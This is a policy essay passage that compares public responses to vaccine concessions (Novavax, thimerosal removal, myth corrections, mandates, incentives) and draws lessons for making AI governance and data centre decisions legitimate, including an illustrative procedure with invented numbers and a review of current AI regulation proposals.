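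Even the low estimate of 11% was far too high. *Interim Recommendation of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (Twentyman, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) reports that 13.9% of US adults, about 36 million people, were unvaccinated in May 2022. If 11% of them had taken Novavax, nearly 4 million would have had a dose. Hammershaimb and colleagues report that Americans had taken 61,387 doses by 30 November, four and a half months after authorisation. Even if each dose had gone to a different unvaccinated adult, fewer than one in 60 of those who had said yes would have had one.

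The mRNA technology did matter to some people, so the expert view reported by Fortune (2022), that the objection to it had probably been "just an excuse", is too harsh. In the Morning Consult survey, 28% of unvaccinated adults considered protein-based vaccines safe, while 17% said the same of mRNA vaccines. But removing the mRNA did not address people's other objections. Among those who refused the protein vaccine, 72% named side effects as a major reason, 66% thought the trials had moved too fast and 49% didn't trust the manufacturer.

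Novavax was also hard to find. ABC11's *Novavax's COVID vaccine rollout off to sluggish start with just 7,000 doses* reports that 385 of the more than 53,000 sites giving COVID-19 vaccines offered it at first, and that it received little promotion. This probably reduced uptake. However, by the end of November sites had used about 6% of the 970,900 doses they had received, so people who really were waiting for Novavax could have gotten it with some effort.

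Novavax's vaccine did better in Australia than in the United States. Clothier, Parker and colleagues (2024), in *Nuvaxovid NVX-CoV2373 vaccine safety profile*, counted 25,496 people in Victoria and Western Australia who took it as their first COVID-19 vaccine. Over 95% of eligible Australians had already had a dose of another vaccine. If the same was true in those two states, fewer than 460,000 eligible residents were unvaccinated, and at least one in 18 of them chose Novavax. The American share was at most one in 580.

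Both states had required large parts of the workforce to get vaccinated, so many Australians who disliked mRNA vaccines had to choose between getting vaccinated and losing their jobs. Novavax gave them an option they could tolerate. Without such pressure, someone who prefers Novavax to Pfizer may still refuse both. Forced-choice conjoint experiments don't detect this.

In France, the Novavax COVID-19 vaccine mostly reached people who had already accepted another one. *Real-World Utilization of the Novavax Adjuvanted Recombinant Protein COVID-19 Vaccine in France* (Read, Kutikova and colleagues, 2026) reports that 9,805 people took it as their first course in spring 2022. By spring 2024, 99.8% of recipients were having a booster. The study, co-written by Novavax employees, presents the vaccine as a valuable choice. That may be true, but mostly for people other than those who had said they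 were waiting for it.

### Taking out the mercury

Thimerosal is a preservative that contains ethylmercury, a form of mercury. In 1999 the FDA found that the vaccines on the childhood schedule could expose some infants to more mercury than one federal guideline allowed. The FDA used a guideline for methylmercury, a more toxic compound, because none existed for ethylmercury. That July the US Public Health Service and the American Academy of Pediatrics called for vaccines without thimerosal as a precaution. Manufacturers removed it from the routine childhood vaccines over the next few years.

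There had been little public demand for the removal. *A Broken Trust*, an account of the dispute over vaccines and autism, describes how the review of mercury in vaccines fed speculation about a link between the two. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a historical review, says that removing an ingredient officials considered safe "sent mixed messages". Some people may have taken the concession as a sign of danger, as with the payment offered in the Swiss village.

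The concession also caused practical problems. Officials advised doctors to delay the first hepatitis B dose for babies whose mothers did not carry the virus. They withdrew this advice in September, when a thimerosal-free version became available. *Variation in hepatitis B immunization coverage rates associated with provider practices* warns that such a quick reversal may have disrupted vaccination.

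Concern about vaccines rose after manufacturers removed thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative, from childhood vaccines. Gallup found that the share of Americans who thought vaccines were more dangerous than the diseases they prevent rose from 6% in 2001 to 9% in 2015, 11% in 2019 and 20% in 2024. In August 2025, more than two decades after the removal, most adults still could not rule out a link between thimerosal and autism. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether thimerosal affects the chances of autism, 51% weren't sure, 10% said it raises them and 37% correctly said it has no effect (Daily Pennsylvanian, 2025).

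Part of the explanation is that thimerosal was only one suspected link between vaccines and autism. A fraudulent 1998 study had blamed the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, which never contained thimerosal, so the removal did nothing to address parents' fears about MMR. Autism diagnoses also kept rising after the removal, which was evidence against the mercury theory, but many believers blamed other ingredients or the number of vaccines instead.

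Uptake could not have risen much in any case, because US childhood vaccination rates were already high. *Addressing Parental Vaccine Hesitancy towards Childhood Vaccines in the United States* notes that they remained so between 2012 and 2017, even as more people came to see vaccines as unsafe or unnecessary. Most worried parents evidently had their children vaccinated anyway.

Officials made the same concession again in 2025. In June, advisers newly appointed by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. voted to recommend only flu vaccines without thimerosal (PBS, 2025), and the health department adopted the recommendation in July (HHS, 2025). By then only a small fraction of flu vaccines contained it. According to the medical site epocrates, officials cited no new safety data and said they wanted to "reestablish confidence". By November 2026 the share of Americans who consider childhood vaccines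 important had risen slightly but remained lower than in earlier decades (Brenan, 2026). Measles outbreaks could explain the rise at least as well as a change to a few flu vaccines.

A larger concession may follow, because President Trump has issued an executive order that calls for splitting MMR into three separate vaccines. KFF (2026) found that about half of parents wrongly believe that spacing out vaccines is healthier for children. If the number of vaccines given at once is the real reason parents refuse, measles vaccination should rise among those who had asked for separate injections. But three injections over several visits would also give every other family more chances to miss one.

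### Correcting a false belief

Fear of autism is the reason US parents most often give for hesitating over the MMR vaccine, according to *The Case for Assessing the Drivers of Measles Vaccine Uptake*. If that fear is also what makes them hesitate, parents who stop believing the vaccine causes autism should become more willing to vaccinate. Correcting the belief is a direct test of whether it affects their decision, although a correction isn't a concession.

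Brendan Nyhan, Jason Reifler and their colleagues tested this with 1,759 US parents in 2011 and published the results in 2014. Some parents read official information that research had found no link between MMR and autism, while a control group read about something unrelated. The correction reduced belief in the link, but among parents with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines, it also cut the share who were very likely to vaccinate a future child from 70% to 45%. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that these parents had called other concerns to mind to defend their attitude.

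In a second experiment, published in 2015, the same researchers corrected the myth that the flu vaccine can cause flu. Belief in the myth fell, but so did the intention to get vaccinated among people who were very worried about side effects.

The fall in intentions has not held up well. Kathryn Haglin repeated the flu experiment in 2017 and found that the correction reduced the false belief without lowering willingness to get vaccinated. Nyhan has since written that such backfire effects are rare. The other half of the finding has survived, that people can give up a false belief about a vaccine without becoming more willing to get it.

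Describing the dangers of the diseases may work better than correcting the objection. In a 2015 experiment with 315 adults, Zachary Horne and his co-authors found that material on the dangers of measles, mumps and rubella improved attitudes to vaccines, while a correction about autism did little. But in the 2014 trial, neither pictures of sick children nor a mother's account of her baby's illness made parents more willing to vaccinate. All these trials measured attitudes or intentions, so they don't show how many children got vaccinated.

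People may also hold the belief less firmly than their stated reason suggests. CIDRAP's *New US poll identifies large ‘malleable middle’ on vaccine misinformation* reports on a May 2026 KFF survey in which 66% of adults had heard the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. Fewer than one in ten firmly believed any of the myths in the survey, but at least half were uncertain. A correction can lower belief and still leave an anxious parent doubtful enough to delay vaccination.

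### Threats to quit

In KFF's June 2021 survey, 92% of unvaccinated workers did not want their employer to require vaccination. That October, 37% of unvaccinated workers told KFF they would leave their job if their employer required them to get vaccinated or tested weekly, and 72% said they would leave if testing was not an option.

Far fewer left their jobs. In the same October survey, 5% of unvaccinated adults said they had quit a job over a vaccine requirement. Houston Methodist, a Texas hospital group with about 26,000 staff, was among the first US employers to impose a mandate, and 153 people resigned or lost their jobs over it. New York City dismissed about 1,430 municipal workers over its mandate in February 2022, less than 1% of its workforce.

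These numbers are an imperfect check on the 72%. Most unvaccinated workers never faced a strict mandate, partly because the Supreme Court blocked the federal rule for large employers in January 2022. Employers also granted religious and medical exemptions, so some people who would have quit didn't have to. And most of the staff at Houston Methodist had already chosen to be vaccinated. If only one in ten were unvaccinated when the mandate came, the 153 departures would be about 6% of those affected, still far below 72%.

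Workers can threaten to quit without following through, and an employer might give way if enough of them make the threat. Some may have been bargaining, like the residents who named a high price for accepting a data centre. Others probably meant it until they considered losing their income. In either case, they may not have come to accept the mandate, and a nurse who took the vaccine under protest may have ended up angrier than before. Employers can largely discount such threats when estimating how many staff will leave, but the threats may be a fair measure of how many will think the decision illegitimate.

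### Distance, time and money

Other people's reasons were practical. They were too busy, couldn't travel or were afraid of losing pay. KFF's June 2021 survey shows why they should be counted separately from people who objected to the vaccine. The table gives the share of unvaccinated adults who called each reason a major one.

| Reason | All | "Wait and see" | "Definitely not" | Hispanic | White |
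|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vaccine is too new | 53% | 67% | 52% | 54% | 54% |
| Just don't want it | 43% | 25% | 63% | 34% | 48% |
| Don't trust the government | 38% | 29% | 55% | 34% | 40% |
| Too busy | 12% | 13% | 6% | 22% | 9% |
| Worried about missing work | 7% | 7% | 3% | 18% | 3% |
| Difficult to travel to a site | 6% | 9% | 3% | 13% | 4% |
| Worried about having to pay | 5% | 7% | 1% | 12% | 2% |

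Practical reasons were common among Hispanic adults, and a third said a mobile clinic in their neighbourhood would make them more likely to get vaccinated. An official who looked only at the first column would miss this and conclude that access hardly mattered. The vaccine was already free to everyone in the US, so people worried about paying needed to hear about a concession the government had already made.

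Workers whose employers gave them paid time off were more likely to be vaccinated, even after KFF adjusted for demographic differences. Employers who offer paid leave may differ in other ways, so this only suggests that leave raised uptake. By September 2021, Hispanic adults had caught up with White adults in vaccination rates in KFF's surveys. Clinics and paid leave probably helped, but fear of the Delta variant may also have contributed.

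In a study published in 2010, Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and their colleagues randomly assigned villages in rural Rajasthan, India, to receive reliable monthly immunisation camps, the same camps with a small gift of lentils and metal plates, or neither. The share of young children who were fully immunised was 6% in villages with neither, 18% in villages with camps alone and 39% in villages where parents also received the gift. The gift couldn't have answered an objection to vaccines, such as a concern about safety, so the parents seem to have had little against vaccination and to have needed a reason to go that day.

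Payment raised uptake less reliably for COVID-19 vaccines. *Do COVID-19 Vaccination Policies Backfire?*, a review of mandates and incentives, covers South African research in which guaranteed payments raised first doses by 7–12% and a US experiment in which they had no effect. Estimates for US lotteries range from no detectable effect to large increases. In KFF's June survey, 23% of unvaccinated adults said a chance of winning a million dollars would make them more likely to get vaccinated. Payment probably works better on people who have been putting something off than on people who have decided against it.

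### Who changed their minds?

Many people who said they would not get a COVID-19 vaccine later got one. *Changing Attitudes toward the COVID-19 Vaccine among North Carolina Participants* surveyed 20,232 people around the New Year of 2021 and followed most of them until mid-May. By then, 99% of those who had been willing were vaccinated, compared with 80% of the unsure and 52.7% of those who had said no. These figures show that intentions correlated with uptake, although the paper concludes that they did not. But a no was a poor predictor of refusal. The participants had volunteered for a COVID-19 study and filled in daily surveys, so they were probably easier to persuade than the general public.

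These people became less hesitant without being offered a concession. Between the two measurements, millions of others had the vaccine and were fine. *The changing vaccine landscape* found a similar change among British students, whose hesitancy fell from 29.4% in October 2020 to 5.9% in March 2021, although nearly half of them dropped out of the study in between.

This fits the pattern of reasons in KFF's data. People who wanted to wait mostly said the vaccine was too new, a concern that would fade with time, and their share of the public was shrinking. People who said they would definitely not get vaccinated were much more likely to cite distrust of the government or to say they just didn't want it, and their share had barely changed since January. Wanting to wait, being unable to get to a vaccination site and losing pay were therefore fairly good predictors of who might still get vaccinated,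 while objections to a missing approval or a particular technology were poor predictors.

Another stated reason proved accurate. In June, 38% of unvaccinated adults said they didn't need the vaccine, and half thought cases were too low for more people to need it. When Delta pushed cases up, it removed this objection and many of them got vaccinated. Officials could not have offered that change as a concession.

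Surveys of the unvaccinated also became less representative of the original doubters over time, because people whose objections had been answered got vaccinated and left the group surveyed. By mid-2021, the reasons given came mostly from people whom earlier offers had failed to persuade, so they would make concessions look less effective than they had been.

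## What does the evidence imply for AI governance that the public accepts as legitimate?

Officials who offer concessions over AI may have any of three aims, which are easy to confuse. They may want to lower opposition, which a poll can measure. They may want to earn *legitimacy*, meaning that the public, including people who dislike the outcome, accepts that officials made the decision rightly. Or they may want to fix whatever the objectors are right about. Officials face a gap between what people do and what they accept, much as an employer's vaccine mandate can raise uptake among people who still think the employer was wrong to impose it.

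A concession can achieve one of these aims and miss the others. Paying every household might lower opposition to a data centre whose noise still keeps the neighbours awake. A fair referendum might lead the losing side to put up with a data centre they dislike as much as ever. A law that made companies ask artists before training on their work might end a wrong without changing the polls, since few people are professional artists.

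### Does a fair process help people accept decisions they dislike?

Political scientists often divide legitimacy by its source. Fritz Scharpf distinguished *input legitimacy*, which comes from the public's say in a decision, from *outcome* (or output) legitimacy, which comes from good results. Vivien Schmidt added *process legitimacy*, which comes from how openly and fairly officials work in between. For an AI law, a referendum would add to input legitimacy, unbiased evaluators and published reasons to process legitimacy, and fewer accidents to outcome legitimacy.

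Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, distinguish people's sense that they ought to obey from whether they actually obey. They argue that this sense depends on whether the government is trustworthy and on *procedural justice*, meaning whether people think it treats them fairly when making decisions.

The psychologist Tom Tyler has studied procedural justice mainly in courts and policing. According to Tyler (2007), in *Does the American Public Accept the Rule of Law?*, people judge a procedure mostly by four things:

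- whether they could state their case
- whether the authority was neutral
- whether it treated them with respect
- whether they trusted its motives

Studies of courts consistently found that people's willingness to accept a decision depended more on whether they thought the process was fair than on whether the decision favoured them. People who lost but thought the process was fair were more likely to accept the result, and they kept to it over time.

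If the same were true of AI policy, governments could win over many opponents by consulting them properly. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, argue that they can't. Most earlier studies measured how fair people thought a procedure was, which governments don't control directly. Someone who has just won will also tend to call the process fair. Esaiasson and his co-authors therefore separate four effects:

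- A: the actual procedure's effect on how fair people think it was
- B: perceived fairness's effect on acceptance
- C: the effect of getting the outcome they wanted on how fair people think the procedure was
- D: the direct effect of getting that outcome on acceptance

The total effects are then:

effect of the procedure = A × B

effect of the outcome = D + (C × B)

Suppose, on a common scale, that a fairer procedure raises perceived fairness by 0.3, and that each unit of perceived fairness raises acceptance of the decision by 0.4. Suppose also that a favorable outcome raises perceived fairness by 0.4 and directly raises acceptance by 0.5. The procedure's total effect on acceptance is then 0.12 (0.3 × 0.4), and the outcome's is 0.66 (0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4). A study that measured only the effect of perceived fairness on acceptance would conclude that fairness matters a great deal, although improving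 the procedure would achieve little. A 2009 review of 500 journal articles on procedural fairness found 52 that varied the actual procedure in an experiment, and only three of those measured acceptance of a decision.

They then ran 27 experiments of their own, 18 with vignettes and nine in the field, and one more to check the results. In a typical vignette, people said whether they supported a ban on religious symbols in local schools. They read that experts, politicians or a referendum could settle the question, then learned who had decided and what the decision was. The researchers varied both. People cared how officials made the decision, but getting the outcome they wanted was by far the strongest influence on acceptance. The researchers also found no sign that a process people thought fair increased acceptance more among losers than among winners.

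The vignettes may understate what a real procedure can do, because reading a paragraph about a referendum is a weak substitute for voting in one. But the two sets of findings can also be reconciled, because the courts Tyler studied decide about one person at a time, and that person can tell their story to the judge. A policy affects everyone at once, and most people have no part in making it.

Fair procedures should help most where an AI system judges an individual, such as a job applicant or someone claiming benefits. The job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment seemed to value a right of appeal partly for its own sake, although the experiment doesn't show whether rejected applicants would accept the result. A fair process will probably reconcile far fewer opponents to a decision about whether a country should build more powerful AI at all.

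People who oppose AI absolutely may be the hardest to reconcile. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues argue that people with a strong moral conviction about an outcome care little whether the procedure was fair, though Tyler has disputed this. If Skitka is right, someone who thinks AI art is wrong won't accept it just because a committee heard both sides.

Politicians can still increase acceptance of a decision by listening to citizens and explaining the decision to them. In a survey experiment and a case study, Esaiasson and his co-authors found that this did more for acceptance than following majority opinion did. It worked only if people believed the politicians had paid attention, and those who disliked the decision were reluctant to believe that.

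### Does an objection deserve an answer that changes no minds?

Suppose experiments showed a job guarantee would hardly reduce opposition to AI, even among people who say they oppose it because of jobs. A government could drop the guarantee and spend the money on something more persuasive, or it could protect the workers anyway.

Officials have reason to address people's stated reasons for opposing AI, even those that don't drive the opposition, because a stated reason is usually also a claim about the world. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were wrong about why they preferred a pair of stockings, but someone who is wrong about why they oppose AI may still be right that it will put people out of work. An official who answers only the reasons that drive opposition could also dismiss any awkward complaint as a rationalisation, and the people who made it would have good grounds for feeling ignored.

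However, concessions cost money and can harm people who never objected. Removing thimerosal from vaccines addressed an objection that few parents had raised and officials thought mistaken, and it may have disrupted hepatitis B vaccination for newborns. Stated reasons are also easy to influence. Three paragraphs attributed to an invented politician made people much more likely to cite job losses. If a government can afford only one concession, it seems wrong to choose one that leaves people as unhappy as before.

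The thimerosal example shows that the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because officials can answer an objection they think is mistaken by explaining why, without conceding anything. The sides still disagree about objections that are correct but whose remedy would persuade nobody. The case for answering these objections is stronger, because the harm is real whether or not public opinion changes. Experiments can help a government choose between equally effective remedies, but a finding that a remedy wouldn't change opinion is a bad reason to leave a harm in place.

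Objections about consent fit this scheme less well. An engineer can check a noise level, but there is no comparable way to check whether "we never agreed to this" calls for a consultation, a referendum or a right to refuse. How much consent is enough depends partly on what people will accept, so their reactions should count for more.

A company could also use these experiments to manage dissent. If it found that an apology lowered opposition by 8 points and a costly noise barrier lowered it by 9, it would have a strong incentive to apologise and skip the barrier. It could also work out which opponents are cheapest to win over, then satisfy just enough of them to win a vote. The psychologist Robert MacCoun, quoted by Esaiasson and colleagues, warned that people's liking for fair procedures leaves them "susceptible to manipulation and exploitation". Esaiasson and colleagues' own results suggest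 that fair procedures are a weaker tool than MacCoun feared. Their finding on listening and explaining is less reassuring, because a politician can seem to listen without changing anything.

The best protection is to decide which objections are correct before testing anything, and to act on those whatever the results. It also helps if someone other than the developer runs the tests and publishes all the results, and if opponents can add their own proposals, including cancelling the project.

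### A procedure, with invented numbers

Suppose a company wants to build an AI data centre in a county, and the county hires a university to test concessions. Engineers first confirm that the original plan would lower the water level in nearby wells. The county makes a different cooling system a condition of the project, and nobody tests whether this is popular.

The university surveys 2,000 adults to estimate how many opponents are conditional, and 60% oppose the project. Of all adults surveyed, 25% describe themselves as absolute opponents, which is an upper limit on the true share, and 35% describe themselves as conditional opponents.

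**The next step is to test the concessions separately and together.** Some weeks later, the same people each read one of four versions of the project, chosen at random. The company's two concessions are to pay for all the new power equipment and to keep to a strict noise limit. The table shows the percentage of all adults who still oppose the project.

| Version of the project | Absolute opponents | Conditional opponents | Total opposed |
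|---|---|---|---|
| Neither concession | 25% | 35% | 60% |
| Pays for power equipment | 24% | 28% | 52% |
| Noise limit | 24% | 26% | 50% |
| Both | 22% | 14% | 36% |

Separately, the concessions cut opposition by 8 and 10 points, a total of 18. Offered together, they cut it by 24. The extra 6 points could come from people who worry about both the bills and the noise and drop their opposition only when both are addressed. With 500 people reading each version, the margin of error is about 6 points for the 24 but about 9 for the extra 6. The county can therefore be confident that the package reduces opposition, but not that the concessions do more together than the sum of their separate effects.

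**Concessions reduce opposition more when they are binding.** The figures in the table apply only if people believe the terms. The university also describes the full package to another 500 people as a promise by the company, and 51% of them oppose the project, so 15 points of the 24-point drop in opposition depend on enforcement. The county writes both concessions into a contract with fines and appoints an inspector with noise meters and access to the electricity company's accounts.

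Before discussing payment, the county holds a vote on whether to negotiate at all and says that it will hold another on the final terms. If the first vote fails, the project ends. Offering money earlier could look like a bribe or crowd out goodwill, as it may have done near Wolfenschiessen. Here 54% vote to negotiate and 56% later approve the terms, which include a yearly payment to the county.

**Measure again.** A year after the data centre opens, 42% of adults oppose it. In a similar county without a data centre, opposition to having one has meanwhile risen from 58% to 63%. The estimated effect is:

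(42 − 60) − (63 − 58) = −23 points

That is close to the 24 points in the test. The university also asks whether the county made the decision in the right way. Of all adults, 64% say yes and so accept the decision as legitimate. They include 50% who don't oppose the result and 14% who do, which is a third of all opponents. According to the inspector's records, the company has paid for its power equipment but broken the noise limit on 12 nights. Opposition has fallen and most people accept the decision, but the neighbours are still right about the noise, and the county should enforce the fines.

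### Applying this to live proposals

The proposals now under discussion differ in which objection they answer and in how easily anyone could check that they had answered it.

| Proposal | Objection it answers | Who could verify it | Whom it leaves unmoved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's outline for legislation | Catastrophic risk and, in part, distrust of AI companies | Government agencies, licensed testers and evaluators inside the companies | People who want a pause, or who object over jobs, profit or consent |
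| Anthropic's leaked bill | Catastrophic risk, once it is imminent | Evaluators who certify themselves, and a federal court | Many safety advocates, and people who object over jobs, profit or consent |
| Data centre disclosure and local vetoes | Higher bills, secret deals and lack of consent | Utility regulators, inspectors and election officials | People who oppose AI itself, and people outside the voting area |
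| Citizens' assemblies on AI | Lack of consent | An independent organiser who publishes the evidence and how it chose the members | Absolute opponents, and many people who did not take part |

Stanton (2026) describes Dario Amodei's November 2026 proposals in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or testers they license would check each model for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and the government could block a release or even a training run. Outside evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. A waiting period would stop a much stronger model from immediately helping to build its successors, and another rule would limit how fast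 capabilities advance across the industry. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*, a newsletter post on the proposals, that Amodei would base this limit on capability, with an agency stopping any model too capable for its safeguards instead of capping the computing power that companies may use.

These rules address the worry about risk more directly than either company's voluntary delay did, because a government would enforce them. In his earlier plan, published in September, Amodei compared outside monitors to bank examiners. Dave Karpf (2026) objected in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank regulators matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. The power to block a model partly meets that objection. By contrast, an essay that OpenAI's leaders published on the same day as Amodei's November outline proposed shared limits on AI but, as Parekh notes, gave the government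 no role in enforcing them.

Verification would depend on staff who may not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised another framework that would let companies release a model if government evaluators missed a deadline, because the rule would then bind companies only as far as the agency's capacity allowed. It also suggested that, with only about five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private assessment industry. Amodei's outline would let the government block models, but it needs the same expertise. California is setting up a registry of AI auditors, and IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* gives the deadline as January 2029.

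Some people who cite risk would remain unsatisfied. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international slowdown, because making superintelligent AI safe could take many years. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". A poll that recorded only that both men worry about risk would not show that they disagree about what to do.

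The outline would do nothing about jobs, which were the truck driver Ron Theusch's first concern. Anthropic separately proposed wage insurance, tax incentives and a larger safety net, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). None of this counts as a concession until Congress passes it. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expected the Democrats to try to regulate AI after they take control of Congress in January, and the Trump administration to veto whatever they passed.

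The draft bill that Politico published in October is much narrower. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

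The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would owe no deference to the department or to the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm of blocking the model, but the draft doesn't mention the harm of allowing it. Evaluators could certify themselves and be paid by the companies they assess, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI expects them to compete by offering the least demanding audit at the lowest price. Hashim prefers the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would license evaluators, though he thinks the draft handles company security and automated AI research better.

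The draft therefore angered many of the people whose objection it was supposed to answer. Someone who cites risk might welcome a "federal AI safety law" in a poll but reject this draft after reading it, so a survey vignette should describe who can block a model and on what grounds.

Anthropic also gave critics little chance to be heard as it drafted the bill. Its head of federal affairs, quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), said that the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices and that the draft left out some newer ideas. Drafting a bill privately is normal, but the public learned its terms from a leak. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides some state laws. In November Amodei, quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), went further and wrote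 that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to be stricter.

Rules that make data centre developers disclose their water use, electricity use and tax breaks address the complaint about secret deals, and a binding local vote addresses the complaint about consent. Outsiders can check compliance with these rules more easily than they can check an AI model's safety. A regulator can read an electricity meter, but testers can still miss dangerous behaviour in a model. The rules also have political support. Parekh reports that candidates who promised tougher data centre rules won governorships in several states, including Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

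Disclosure alone gives residents little, because knowing how much water a data centre will use doesn't let them avoid it. It could even increase opposition if the figures are bad, which would be reasonable and wouldn't justify secrecy. A veto would let residents act on the information, but those who wanted the tax revenue may resent a rejection, and households elsewhere on the grid may pay for an approval they had no vote on. A larger voting area would include more of those households but give the nearest neighbours less influence, a problem that arose over nuclear waste in Switzerland and Nevada. Neither rule would satisfy someone who objects to AI itself, since the company can build in the next county.

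In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose residents by lottery so that the group resembles the population. Members hear evidence, question experts and recommend a policy. This is the most direct answer to the objection that nobody asked the public about AI, and an assembly could consider questions that local votes can't, such as whether companies should build superintelligence. Tyler's research suggests that people want a chance to speak before a neutral body that treats them with respect, which an assembly also provides.

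But only the members get that experience. Everyone else just hears what a group of strangers concluded, and may judge the assembly by whether they like the conclusion. Voting also seems to affect legitimacy. Persson, Esaiasson and Gilljam compared deliberation with direct voting in small groups, and participants saw procedures that included a vote as more legitimate than those without one. A government could follow an assembly with a referendum, so that members did the detailed work and everyone had a say. It would also have to commit in advance to acting on the result, unlike the British government in *GM Nation?*, which kept the decision for itself.

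Absolute opponents are unlikely to accept an assembly that approves what they reject, and some may refuse to take part. Other opponents might accept its decision as legitimate. A survey could test this by telling all respondents that the government had approved a use of AI they oppose, and also telling a random half that an assembly had recommended it after hearing both sides. If more people in that half said the government had made the decision in the right way, but just as many opposed the use, the assembly would have made the decision more legitimate without reducing opposition.
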